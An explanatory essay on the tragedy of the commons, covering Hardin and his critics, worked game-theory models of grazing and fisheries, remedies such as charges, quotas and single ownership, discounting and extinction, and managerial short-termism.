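# The Tragedy of the Commons, Races to the Bottom and Competition Among AI Developers

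## What a tragedy of the commons is

A tragedy of the commons happens when people who share a resource each act in their own interest, and together use it so heavily that all of them are worse off than if they had all used less. The phrase comes from the American biologist Garrett Hardin. People now apply it to fisheries, traffic jams and polluted air, and lately to companies competing to build advanced AI.

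Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, asked readers to imagine a pasture open to anyone with cattle. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the money from selling it. The animal also eats grass that other cattle would have eaten, but that loss is shared among everyone who grazes there, so the herder bears only a fraction of it. Because the gain exceeds the herder's share of the loss, the herder adds the animal. Every other herder has the same reason to add animals, and they keep doing so until the grass runs out.

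Hardin's arithmetic is imprecise at one point. He put the gain from an extra animal at nearly +1 and the damage at −1, but with those totals the group would lose about as much as it gained, so it would not be ruined. A tragedy requires the total damage to be larger than the gain, but each herder's share of the damage to be smaller than the gain. Suppose ten herders use the pasture, and an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does 4 worth of damage, spread evenly among the ten. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.4, a net gain of 0.6, while the group as a whole loses 3. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 4.

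The tragedy also requires the pasture to be nearly full. Hardin granted that an open pasture may work for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep down the numbers of people and cattle. He gave the example of a plainsman who killed a bison for its tongue and left the rest. This did no great harm when the herds were vast, but it would appall people once only a few thousand bison remained.

In economics, a shared resource, often called a commons, is something many people can use, where each person's use leaves less for the others and it is hard to keep anyone out. Fish in the open sea are a commons, but an idea is not, because any number of people can use it without using it up. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person whose action caused it, such as the neighbours' loss when one herder's cow eats grass their cows could have eaten. Hardin pointed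 out that pollution is the same problem in reverse. The factory owner puts waste into the river instead of taking something out, and again bears only part of the cost.

Little of this was new in 1968. In lectures printed in 1833, the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd pointed out that an owner who puts too many animals on his own field leaves his own animals short of food, but on a common most of the animals that go short belong to other people. Lloyd was explaining why the cattle on English commons were so "puny and stunted", a question Hardin quoted in his later encyclopedia entry, *Tragedy of the Commons*. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) attributed what people called overexploitation of fisheries to boats competing for fish that no one owns, which leaves no profit after the cost of fishing.

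Lloyd and Hardin differed on whether herders understand the effect of adding animals. In *Cold War Pastures* (2013), the historian Fabien Locher reads Lloyd's peasants as not noticing it, because each added animal makes all the others only slightly thinner, and Hardin's herders as fully aware of it. The difference matters for the remedy. If ignorance were the trouble, someone could count the cattle, publish the figures and expect the herders to cut back, but Hardin's herders would add another cow even after reading the figures.

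### Two herders and four numbers

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe the trap in a small example. Two herders, Ada and Ben, share a pasture that is already full. Each decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hold back or add animals. Each number is what a herder ends up with, and higher is better.

| | Ben holds back | Ben adds |
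|---|---|---|
| Ada holds back | Ada 3, Ben 3 | Ada 0, Ben 5 |
| Ada adds | Ada 5, Ben 0 | Ada 1, Ben 1 |

If Ben holds back, Ada gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by adding. If Ben adds, she gets 0 by holding back and 1 by adding. She does better by adding in both cases, so she doesn't need to guess what Ben will do. A choice that is best for a player whatever the others do is called a dominant strategy. Ben faces the same payoffs, so adding is his dominant strategy too, and they each get 1 when they could each have had 3.

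That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. In a Nash equilibrium, no one can do better by changing only their own choice. If Ada alone returns to restraint, she drops from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either of them could go from 3 to 5 by abandoning it. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and this one has the lowest combined total in the table, 2 compared with 6 for mutual restraint.

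A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which harming the other is each player's dominant strategy, though both would do better if both held back. The name comes from a story about two arrested suspects, each of whom can shorten his own sentence by testifying against the other. Whether a game is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the order of the four numbers, not their size. If the 5 were a 2, adding alone would bring less than mutual restraint, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, because Ada would do best by holding back as long as she expected Ben to do so. Anyone who calls a real conflict a prisoner's dilemma therefore needs some evidence that a player gains more by abandoning restraint alone than when everyone holds back.

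The table also assumes that Ada and Ben cannot hold each other to an agreement. They might promise beforehand to hold back, but with the same payoffs each would still gain by breaking the promise. Real people may not behave this way. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, complain that Hardin's set-up assumes away the possibility that herders talk to each other and find ways to cooperate. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent a career showing that they often do.

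### Open access and managed commons

Most of the pastures Europeans called commons were regulated, unlike Hardin's. Villages set the dates on which grazing began and ended and allowed animals on the land only in daylight. Owners needed enough feed of their own to keep their animals at night and out of season, which by itself limited how many they could bring. Where overgrazing was still a risk, each user got a quota, for instance one horse, two cows, ten hogs and six geese. The English called this stinting.

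The agricultural economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975), in *"Common Property" as a Concept in Natural Resources Policy*, described these rules to argue that common property has owners, who can keep everyone else off. Economists had been using the term for things that no one owned, such as fish on the high seas. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop also denied that overgrazing ended the British commons. They argued that feudal lords enclosed the land because sheep had become profitable and because more intensive farming had displaced the fallow and stubble on which villagers had grazed their animals together.

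Some commons lasted for centuries, which is good evidence that ruin is not inevitable. It is weaker evidence that people looked after them well, and the stunted cattle Lloyd described suggest that some people did not. But the pasture in Hardin's argument has no set grazing dates, quotas or defined membership. It is under open access, which means that anyone may use a shared resource without limit or rule.

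The main correction to Hardin addresses two conceptual mistakes, which Frischmann and colleagues distinguish. First, he confused a resource with the way people govern it. A pasture is a resource, and its ruin is not inevitable, because "open to all" is a rule of access that people can change. Second, he treated open access and commons as the same thing. Under open access, nobody owns the resource and nobody can exclude anyone, whereas in a commons a community holds the resource, knows who its members are and sets the terms on which they share it. In this usage, a commons is an arrangement among people, not the field or fishery they share. Few writers use the word this strictly, so "shared resource" is a safer term for the field or fishery itself. The second mistake is the more damaging one because it led Hardin to predict ruin for places that had rules to prevent it.

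Hardin came to accept most of this. In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) wrote that, to judge from his critics, his "weightiest mistake" was leaving out the word "unmanaged". He now said that a managed commons may work or fail, depending on the details, while an unmanaged one is certain to be ruined once use exceeds capacity. In the encyclopedia entry, he cited stinting as an example of management. He also gave an example that needs no written quota, the Hutterite religious colonies in the northwestern United States, where he said shame keeps people contributing until a colony nears 150 members.

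The concession is a large one, though Hardin made it sound smaller by classing every managed commons as either socialism or free enterprise. A village that limits grazing on its own pasture fits neither category well. In their review *The Tragedy of the Commons: Twenty-Two Years Later*, Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) found a surprising number of cases in which users had themselves restricted access to a resource and made rules for using it sustainably.

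Some economists go further and attribute the whole problem to missing property rights. Karpoff (2021), in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, argues that Hardin blamed free choice and a crowded planet when the real cause is that no one has an exclusive right to the resource. He notes that crowding isn't necessary, since two boats racing for the best fishing spot can waste much of the fishery's value. He is right that access is the central problem, but the exclusive right doesn't have to belong to a private owner. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop report that when villagers in parts of Germany and Switzerland divided their common forests into private woodlots, the lots were mostly too small to manage well and declined until governments stepped in, while many forests that stayed in common ownership became models of good forestry.

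Hardin's favourite picture supports a weaker conclusion than the one he drew from it. Satellite photographs of northern Africa in 1974 showed a dark patch of 390 square miles, which was a fenced private ranch full of grass, surrounded by devastated land. The ranchers had divided their land into five parts and grazed one part each year, leaving it to recover for the next four. The land outside had neither a fence nor a rotation. The comparison is strong evidence that open grazing in a drought is disastrous, but it cannot separate the effect of private ownership from the effect of rotation, which a group of herders might also have adopted if they could keep others out.

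Rules do not guarantee success either. An international commission set catch quotas for Newfoundland's cod from 1970, and Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977. The magazine Distillations reports in *A Tragedy with No End* (2024) that the commission overestimated the stock and the Canadian government helped its own fishing companies to grow. By 1992, when the government banned cod fishing, the mass of cod in the sea had fallen 93 percent in thirty years.

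### What Hardin wanted the argument for

Hardin's main concern was human population rather than grazing, and on Locher's reading the cattle also stand for the herders' children. In a section headed "Freedom to breed is intolerable", Hardin rejected the United Nations' position that family size is for the family to decide. He thought appeals to conscience were useless, because people who heeded them would have fewer children than those who did not, and conscience itself would die out. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of those affected. His examples were mild, among them taxes, parking meters and laws against robbing banks, but for childbearing he meant limits imposed by government.

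Hardin supported eugenics all his life, Locher writes, and in a 1950 textbook he endorsed sterilizing people he called feeble-minded. He later opposed international food aid. In 2023 the University of California, Santa Barbara, where he had taught for decades, condemned his nativist, ableist and eugenicist views as "morally repugnant".

None of this settles whether the pasture argument is sound. Gordon had reached much the same result for fisheries fourteen years earlier without any theory of who should have children. The conclusion follows from the payoffs and open access, regardless of who states it. Hardin's case for limiting births also assumes that parents pass much of the cost of a child on to strangers, which a reader can reject while still accepting the pasture argument. He thought welfare payments had that effect, which is one reason he attacked them.

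Ada and Ben need something that makes adding animals less attractive, and in this model it doesn't have to be state coercion. A penalty of 3 on anyone who adds would turn the 5 in the table into 2 and the 1 into −2, and holding back would then be each herder's dominant strategy. A government fine could do this, as could a village quota with a penalty attached or strong enough contempt from neighbours.

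### Three questions under one name

People use Hardin's phrase for three different problems, and an answer to one of them can leave the others untouched.

A group overuses a shared resource because each user gets the whole benefit of using it but bears only part of the harm, and nothing limits how much anyone takes. This explanation applies only to resources that can be used up, such as grass or fish.

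Competition can lower standards even when no resource is running out. In a 1960 article that Frischmann and colleagues discuss, Hardin quoted the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand on two sellers who keep undercutting each other to win back buyers, with no limit to how far prices fall. The buyers benefit. But if the sellers fund the lower prices by no longer cleaning their waste water, the same rivalry harms the people downstream.

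One user of a commons can't prevent overuse by holding back, because others will take what he leaves. Two US government biologists described this problem in a 1919 report on overfishing in Alaska, which Karpoff quotes. They wrote that whatever fish one cannery owner left in the stream to spawn, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans." Even an owner who fully understood the danger could not prevent overfishing alone. The biologists proposed leasing out the fishing grounds or assigning rights to them, which no cannery owner could do himself.

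## The overuse game worked through with numbers

In the table, Ada and Ben could only hold back or add animals, but real herders also decide how many to keep. When the model includes that decision, a herder who cuts back alone is worse off both because she has fewer animals and because her neighbour responds by keeping more.

Suppose each animal earns its owner 120 − G after the cost of buying and keeping it, where G is the number of animals on the pasture. Each animal earns 60 if 60 graze there, and nothing if 120 do. An extra animal therefore reduces the earnings of every animal already there by 1. This linear version is a textbook exercise, and SMU's *Problem Set 2* (2022), from a university course on strategic behaviour, has students solve it for two farmers.

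Total profit is G × (120 − G). It peaks at 3,600 with 60 animals. With either 50 or 70 animals, it is 3,500.

### How many animals each herder keeps

Suppose Ben has 40 animals. Ada's fortieth animal earns 40 and lowers the earnings of each of her other 39 by 1, so she gains 1 by adding it. A forty-first would earn 39 but lower the earnings of the rest of her herd by 40, so she stops at 40. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so 40 each is the Nash equilibrium. Together they keep 80 animals, 20 more than the number that would maximize their combined earnings.

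Ada counts the damage to her own herd but not the equal damage to Ben's. *Understanding property rights through the lens of game theory*, a set of University of Ottawa lecture notes, attributes all of the overuse to that omission.

The same reasoning works for any number of herders. A herder with g animals stops when what another animal would earn equals what it would take from her own herd:

120 − G = g

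If n identical herders share the pasture, G is n × g, and solving for g gives

g = 120/(n + 1) and G = 120n/(n + 1)

Each animal also earns 120/(n + 1), so a herder's profit is that number squared.

| Herders | Animals each | Total animals | Profit per herder | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 10 | 110 | 100 | 1,100 |

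With n users, the total is 2n/(n + 1) times the best total. A chapter on common property from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, gives the same result for fishing boats. Two users exceed the best total by a third, and as more join, the total approaches twice the best.

The University of Oregon's *John Public's Practice Game Web Page*, a sample page for a classroom game, shows fifteen farmers grazing 574 cows on a pasture where 300 would have produced the most milk. They got about a sixth of that maximum. The equilibrium for the pasture is about 562 cows. The players may be invented, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but isn't evidence about people.

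### Why profit vanishes as users multiply

With 119 herders, each keeps a single animal that earns 1, so the pasture earns 119 in total when it could earn 3,600. No herder looks greedy, because each keeps only about half an animal more than an equal share of the herd size that would earn the most. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2016), in *Harvesting the Commons*, make the general point that in a large group each herder's distortion is small, but their sum is not.

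Gordon reached this result for fisheries when he wrote that the sea's resources "yield no economic rent". Rent here means the revenue left after every cost, including what the fishermen could have earned in other work. When rent is zero, boats can still land plenty of fish and crews can still make a living, but they have lost the surplus the fishery could have earned them.

The FAO chapter gives a simpler example that involves no strategy, a lake where one boat could catch all the fish. We can add numbers by assuming that the fish are worth 1,000 and a boat costs 100 to rent. A second boat adds nothing to the total catch but takes half of it, and because 500 is more than 100, someone rents it. Others follow until there are ten boats, each catching 100 worth of fish and paying 100 in rent. The total rent now equals the entire value of the fish, and nine of the boats are unnecessary.

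The pasture works the same way if newcomers must pay something to start. If entry costs 100, eleven herders come in, and the entry cost uses up everything they earn. If entry costs 1, there is room for 119. Similarly, cheaper boats will not make fishermen richer for long if anyone can buy one. Dasgupta and colleagues use this two-step version of the game, in which people first decide whether to enter and then choose their herds, to complete Gordon's account. Mamada, Lampert and Perrings, in *Potential Games and the Tragedy of the Commons*, likewise find that the costs of access and production determine how many users an open resource ends up with.

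The FAO chapter cites 1994 estimates from The Economist that Iceland and the European Economic Community could have cut their fleets by 40 percent, and Norway by two-thirds, and still caught as much fish. Similarly, 90 animals on the pasture earn no more than 30 would. The estimates show that there were too many boats, but open access may not be the only reason, since governments also subsidised fishing fleets.

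Keeping newcomers out therefore helps a great deal, even if no rule limits the existing herders. Without such a rule, two herders together earn 89 percent of the maximum total profit, while eleven together earn less than a third of it.

### What happens when one herder cuts back

Ada now does the right thing and cuts her herd from 40 to 30. If Ben kept his 40, each animal would earn 50, and Ada's profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,500. But each animal now has more grass, so Ben gains by adding animals. His best reply is half of what Ada leaves, (120 − 30)/2, or 45 animals.

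| | Ada's animals | Ben's animals | Ada's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither holds back | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Ada alone cuts to 30 | 30 | 45 | 1,350 | 2,025 |
| Both keep 30 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Ada took ten animals off the pasture and Ben added five. Total profit rose from 3,200 to 3,375, but Ben's profit rose by more than that increase, so Ada earned less than before. If both keep 30 animals, they each earn 1,800, which is better for both than where they started. That arrangement isn't stable, because either of them could earn 2,025 by going up to 45 while the other stays at 30.

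In a larger group, the other herders replace nearly all the animals that one herder removes. If one of eleven herders removes all ten of her animals, the other ten herders add about nine between them. She gives up her entire income, and the total number of animals on the pasture falls by only about one.

The offset also gives a herder who can move first a reason to keep more animals. If Ada stocks the pasture before Ben and he has to take her herd as given, her best choice is 60 animals. Ben then keeps 30, and she earns 1,800 to his 900. The University of Ottawa notes suggest this as one possible explanation for the very unequal herds that the economists Johnson and Libecap described on Indian reservations in the American Southwest. Johnson and Libecap instead attributed the inequality to large herds costing less per animal to run. Unequal herds alone don't show which explanation is right.

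A herder who held back would gain if Ben copied her. The FAO chapter sets out a 1983 argument by the economists Cornes and Sandler that users of a commons should take account of how others will react. A herder who expects the other to match her exactly will choose 30, and if both expect this, they reach the best total. But Cornes and Sandler also wanted such expectations to be true, and Ben's best reply to 30 is still 45, so he won't copy her unless something makes him.

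### A charge, a quota or a single owner

One way to change Ben's reply is to charge for each animal. With a charge of t, a herder stops when 120 − G − t = g. The best total needs G to be 60 and each herd to be 60/n, so

t = 60 − 60/n

For two herders, the charge is 30. At the best total, Ben has 30 animals, and each loses 1 in value when Ada adds another, so the charge equals the damage she used to ignore. The charge is 48 with five herders and about 54.5 with eleven.

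Ada and Ben may still hate the charge. Each earns 1,800, pays 900 and keeps 900, much less than the 1,600 each made by overgrazing. They come out ahead only if they get the money back, and the refund must not grow with the size of the herd or it would cancel the charge. A refund of 900 each leaves both with 1,800.

Whoever sets the charge has to count the animals and know how quickly crowding reduces earnings. The right charge also changes when herders arrive or leave. With a charge of 30, five herders would keep 75 animals between them.

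A quota of 30 animals each reaches the same total and lets the herders keep the whole 1,800. But Ada can gain 225 by secretly keeping 45 while Ben obeys. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine must be more than 900 to deter her. Schelling (1973) noted in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* that enforcement usually depends on whether someone can monitor individual choices or only their sum. If villagers can see that the grass is thin but not whose animals ate it, they know someone cheated but can't tell whom to fine.

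A quota also has to cover the whole resource and everyone who uses it. If a third herder arrives and also gets 30 animals, the total rises from 60 to 90. Under American fisheries rules quoted in a document from the FTC, the US competition regulator, managers should treat a fish stock as a unit throughout its range where practicable. If they divide up fishing privileges, they must do so fairly, promote conservation and give no one an excessive share. These conditions concern who gets what, which the model doesn't determine because a split of 30 and 30 produces the same total profit as 50 and 10.

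A single owner bears all the losses from crowding, so she keeps 60 animals and earns 3,600 without a charge or a quota, provided she can keep other people's animals out. The University of Ottawa notes treat two herders who decide on the total together as equivalent to an exclusive owner. A fence down the middle would also work on a pasture, though fences are less useful at sea. Ada and Ben would each keep 30 animals on their own side, assuming each added animal crowds half the pasture twice as much as it would the whole.

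Going from eleven herders to one owner raises total profit from 1,100 to 3,600, but ten people lose the 100 they were earning. The owner could pay them all back and still have 2,600, but nothing in the model makes her do so. The usual advice is to restrict entry so that the remaining fishermen earn more, and Bromley, in *Economic Efficiency in Common Property Natural Resource Use*, saw this advice as a sign that the theory was poorly developed. *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, an article in the magazine *Choices*, attacks American policy as a "free gift" and traces its incoherence to Gordon's paper. These are good objections to handing out valuable rights for nothing, but they don't weaken Gordon's explanation of why the profit disappeared.

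All of these remedies cost something to run. The psychologist Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, warned that policing or rewarding people can cost more than a group gains from cooperation. Ada and Ben can gain at most 400 between them, so an inspector who costs 500 would make them poorer. Eleven herders could gain 2,500, so they could afford one. Faysse (2005), in *Coping with the Tragedy of the Commons*, a review of game-theory research, concludes that no form of ownership works everywhere. Even a group that knows exactly who its members are can fail to limit what they take.

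### When the choice is yes or no

Some harmful acts are yes-or-no choices. *The Commons Dilemma Game* (Dawes, 1973) begins with drivers deciding whether to buy an anti-pollution device for their cars. A driver who doesn't buy one keeps the money, while everyone breathes the exhaust.

Each person who acts gains b and causes the group a total loss of c, shared equally among all n members, including the person who acts. With b = 10, c = 100 and n = 20, a person who acts gains 10 and loses 100/20 = 5 from that action.

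| Number of others who act | Result for someone who refrains | Result for someone who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | −50 | −45 |
| 19 | −95 | −90 |

Acting is better by 5 in every row, so it is a dominant strategy. All twenty people act and each loses 90, though they would all have stayed at 0 if no one had acted. The trap on Hardin's pasture arises only when c/n is less than b, so that each person acts, and c is more than b, so that all of them lose. So c must be between b and n × b, which here is between 10 and 200. In 1980 Dawes called games of this kind social dilemmas.

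The harm can be only slightly larger than the benefit. Dawes imagined ten owners who each graze one 1,000-pound bull on a shared pasture. Adding an eleventh bull would reduce every bull's weight to 900 pounds. The owner who added it would have 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the total on the pasture would fall from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. In the formula's terms, b is 900 and c is 1,000. That owner gains 800 pounds, and the group as a whole loses 100.

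Group size matters too, which is why Faysse also calls free riding the "1/n problem". In a group of eight, the act that costs 100 in total would cost the person doing it 12.5, more than the benefit of 10, so no one would do it. In a group of a thousand, that person would bear only 0.1. In this calculation, the people who act are also the ones who suffer. If the whole cost fell on outsiders, the twenty would have no common interest in stopping.

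Ada's best herd size, by contrast, depends on Ben's. It is 40 if he keeps 40, 45 if he keeps 30, and 20 if he keeps 80. She therefore has no dominant strategy, which is why the FAO chapter says the prisoner's dilemma is useful only as a first approximation to the commons. *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Carrozzo Magli, Della Posta and Manfredi, 2021) reports that researchers have not agreed on the right game. Some of the disagreement may arise from how many choices a writer allows. If Ada and Ben may keep only 30 or 40 animals, 40 is the better choice whatever the other does, so their game is a prisoner's dilemma, but it is not one if they can choose any number.

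The difference matters most to people trying to cooperate when not everyone will join. Schelling asked how many people must refrain together before they are better off than if no one did. In the yes-or-no game with twenty people, the answer is three. If three refrain and seventeen act, the three lose 85 each instead of 90. They may resent the seventeen, who lose only 75 each. But the three still gain, because the others were already acting and can't act any more.

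On the pasture, herders outside an agreement can always add animals. Suppose three of the five herders agree to run a single joint herd and choose the size that earns them the most. The joint herd and the two outsiders each settle at 30 animals. The three partners share 900, so each gets 300, less than the 400 each earned before. If four of the five join, they earn the same as before. Only an agreement among all five makes its members better off.

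## Why future losses do not restrain present use

On the pasture, Ada and Ben lose money in the same season they keep too many animals. In a fishery, most of the loss comes later, because a fish caught this year can't breed next year.

Advice to think further ahead suits an owner who overfishes because he cares little about later years. It does much less for people who care a great deal about those years but expect others to take whatever fish they leave. It may also do little for a manager who knows he is harming his company's future but whose pay and job depend on this year's results.

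### An owner who would rather have the money now

Economists compare payoffs at different dates by discounting the later ones, which means counting them as worth less than the same amount today. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that someone gives to a payoff one period later. If banks pay 5 percent annual interest, 95 today grows to about 100 in a year, so 100 next year is worth about 95 now, and δ is about 0.95. The weight shrinks with each further year. At 5 percent, a loss of 100 in fifty years counts as less than 9 today, and at 10 percent as less than 1.

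If a species breeds slowly enough, a single owner may make the most money by killing every animal and putting the proceeds in the bank, even though he bears all the later losses himself. The mathematician Colin Clark showed this in 1973, contradicting Crutchfield and Zellner's 1962 study of the Pacific halibut fishery. That study had concluded that a single owner would never reduce the stock below the size that gives the largest sustainable catch, however heavily he discounted the future.

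Suppose one company owns all the whales in an ocean with room for 100,000. When there are N whales, their number grows each year by

0.1 × N × (1 − N/100,000)

The whale population grows by almost 10 percent a year when whales are few and not at all when the ocean is full. It adds the most whales each year when there are 50,000, and at that size the company could catch 2,500 a year forever. In this example, a whale also sells for the same price and costs the same to catch, however many are left.

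When there are N whales in the ocean, one more adds 0.1 × (1 − 2N/100,000) whales to the yearly growth. As long as that figure is below the interest rate, the company gains by selling a whale and banking the money.

| Interest rate | Whales the company keeps | Yearly catch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| 4 percent | 30,000 | 2,100 |
| 6 percent | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| 10 percent or more | 0 | 0 |

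If the company starts with 50,000 whales and the interest rate is 4 percent, it sells 20,000 at once. It then catches 400 fewer each year than it could have, but the interest on the sale is worth 800 whales a year. At 12 percent, selling all 50,000 earns interest worth 6,000 whales a year, and keeping any of them would lower the company's income.

An owner profits from driving a species to extinction only if the interest rate exceeds the fastest rate at which the species can multiply, and even the last animals sell for more than it costs to catch them. Clark's example was the blue whale, which breeds slowly. For many fish species, boats have to search longer as the stock shrinks, so the owner stops while some are left. Small fish that swim in dense schools are easier to find even when few remain.

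Economists disagree about how often real fisheries meet these conditions. Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that the most profitable stock is in practice larger than the one that gives the largest sustainable catch, and that extinction is no threat even at high interest rates. Clark and colleagues replied that the risk of extinction depends on how catches respond to fishing effort and the size of the stock. Killing off the species never pays if doubling both more than doubles the catch. If the catch only doubles, as it does in Grafton's own model of one fishery, or rises by less, extinction pays at some combination of prices, costs and interest rates.

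Clark also assumes that the owner gains as much from the thousandth whale he sells in a year as from the first. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped that assumption and found that an interest rate above the species' growth rate leads to extinction only if the stock starts small. Some species can't survive below a certain number, and Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that an owner who starts with few enough of them does best by harvesting them all, whatever the interest rate.

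### Patient rivals

The economist Anthony Scott pointed out in 1955 that an owner who cared only about the current season would fish until no profit was left. Gordon had shown a year earlier that boats under open access do the same, so we can't tell from a depleted fishery alone whether impatience or rivalry depleted it.

The American buffalo nearly died out in the nineteenth century, although no owner had decided to sell off the herds. The buffalo and sharks are the two main cases in *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023). Drawing on earlier work by Taylor, Noack and Costello (2022) attribute the slaughter to new technology, growing demand and failed institutions in *Credit Markets, Property Rights, and the Commons*.

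*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same stock year after year, each deciding how much to catch knowing that the other is doing the same. Impatience and rivalry can vary separately in the model. A later paper, *Fish Wars*, extends it to any number of countries.

A stock that nobody has fished for a long time has size 1. Each year the countries catch some of the stock and leave an amount y, which grows to y^α by the next year, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.95, a remaining stock of 0.5 grows to only about 0.52 in a year. A country that catches c gets a benefit of log c, so a 1 percent larger catch adds the same benefit whether the catch is big or small. Each country weights next year's benefit by δ.

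Start with a single owner. If he leaves 1 percent more fish this year, the stock is α percent larger next year, α² percent larger the year after, and so on, and his catches grow in the same proportion. After discounting, these gains add up to

αδ + (αδ)² + (αδ)³ + … = αδ/(1 − αδ)

If αδ is 0.9, the sum is 9, so leaving 1 percent more is worth nine times as much to him as catching 1 percent more. He therefore does best when he leaves nine times what he catches, which is 90 percent of the stock, a share equal to αδ.

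When two countries share the stock, each does the same sum. A fish that one of them leaves raises the later catches of both, but each country counts only its own, just as Ada counted only the damage to her own herd. Each therefore catches one-ninth of what remains at the end of the season. The two catches and the remainder have to add up to the whole stock, so the remainder is 9/11 of it, or 82 percent. With n countries, the fraction left is

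αδ/(n − (n − 1)αδ)

| Countries | Each catches | All catch | Left in the sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 82% |
| 5 | 7% | 36% | 64% |
| 10 | 5% | 53% | 47% |

The difference between 90 and 82 percent compounds over time. If α is 0.95 and δ is about 0.947, then αδ is 0.9. In the long run, a single owner who didn't discount would keep the stock at 38 percent of its unfished size, while one who discounts would keep it at 14 percent. With a second, equally patient country, the stock falls to 2 percent, and the two countries together catch less than a third of what the single owner would.

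Making everyone more patient helps, but in this example single ownership helps more. If ten countries valued next year's catch as much as this year's, they would leave 66 percent of the stock each year instead of 47 percent. A single owner with the countries' original level of patience would leave 90 percent. To leave only 47 percent, that owner would have to value next year's catch half as much as this year's.

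In this solution, each country bases its catch only on the current number of fish, not on past catches. If countries also take past catches into account, they can threaten each other with retaliation. A 1982 working paper also titled *The Great Fish War* examined when this threat could enforce cooperation. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, gave conditions under which strategies that depend on past behaviour lead to an outcome that no country could improve on without hurting another. Patience matters more here, since a country that cares about later years has more to lose from retaliation. But cooperation still depends on the threat, which requires someone to notice cheating and others to believe that punishment will follow.

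### Managers and this year's earnings

A company can also damage its own future even when no rival would take what it leaves. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) explained how this can happen even if investors are perfectly rational.

A company's earnings in any year depend partly on lasting factors and partly on luck, and investors see only the total. They reasonably take higher earnings now as a sign of higher earnings later. The manager can raise this year's earnings by cutting something that would have paid off next year, such as the time his staff spend on clients. This reduces next year's earnings by more than it adds to this year's, and investors can't see how much of the increase came from such cuts. He cares about today's share price, perhaps because he plans to sell some of his shares or because a low price would invite a takeover.

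Investors understand this, so they subtract the borrowing they expect. If they expect 5 million, they treat reported earnings of 105 million as 100 million. A manager who refused to borrow would report 100 million, and investors would treat it as 95 million, so he borrows the 5 million. Investors then value the company correctly, but it has still lost the investments he gave up.

Managers and investors would both prefer that managers didn't inflate earnings and investors didn't discount the reported figures. But if investors took the figures at face value, any manager could gain by inflating them. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, though the players are a manager and his own investors, not two competing companies.

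In Stein's model, the manager borrows until the cost next year of one more dollar today equals

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πa/r)

Here r is the return that shareholders require, π is the share of his stock that the manager will sell this year, and a is how much investors raise their forecast of each later year's earnings for every extra dollar of earnings they see today. If r is 10 percent and the manager sells no stock, the cost is 1.10, so he gives up only projects that return less than 10 percent, as shareholders would want. If he sells 5 percent of his stock and a is 0.2, the cost is 1.27, and he gives up projects that return as much as 27 percent. If a is 0.5 instead, he gives up projects that return as much as 45 percent.

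The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that the stock market does no such harm. He pointed out that start-ups with no profits sold for high prices, and that share prices generally rose when companies announced new investment. Stein answered that investors can learn very little about a start-up's future from its current earnings, so a is small and its manager has little reason to inflate them. He added that share prices should rise on news of investment even if managers approve only projects with very high returns, so the rise doesn't show that managers are investing enough.

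*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* also supports Jensen's side. Shareholders who plan to sell soon don't have to wait for an investment to pay off, because they gain as soon as the share price reflects it. That is true of a new factory, which investors can see, but Stein's argument concerns spending that they can't tell apart from ordinary costs, such as a temporary price cut to win customers.

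He offers the suggestive case of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that invested in young technology firms through a subsidiary. Those firms' losses didn't appear in its income statement until 1985, when accounting rules changed. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its spending on in-house research kept growing. One company's accounts can't rule out other reasons for the drop.

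### Evidence from companies

The model is hard to test because the spending that managers are most tempted to cut is also the least visible in company accounts. Researchers can instead ask the managers. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed executives at 401 companies, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed another 20.

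To meet an earnings target, 80 percent of the executives surveyed said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. One executive explained, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." To make earnings smoother, 78 percent would give up some value.

The survey also described a project that would return 16 percent to a company whose capital cost 12 percent, but would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. If the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80 percent on average. If the project would make the company narrowly miss them, the average fell sharply to 59 percent, though that still made the project more likely than not to proceed.

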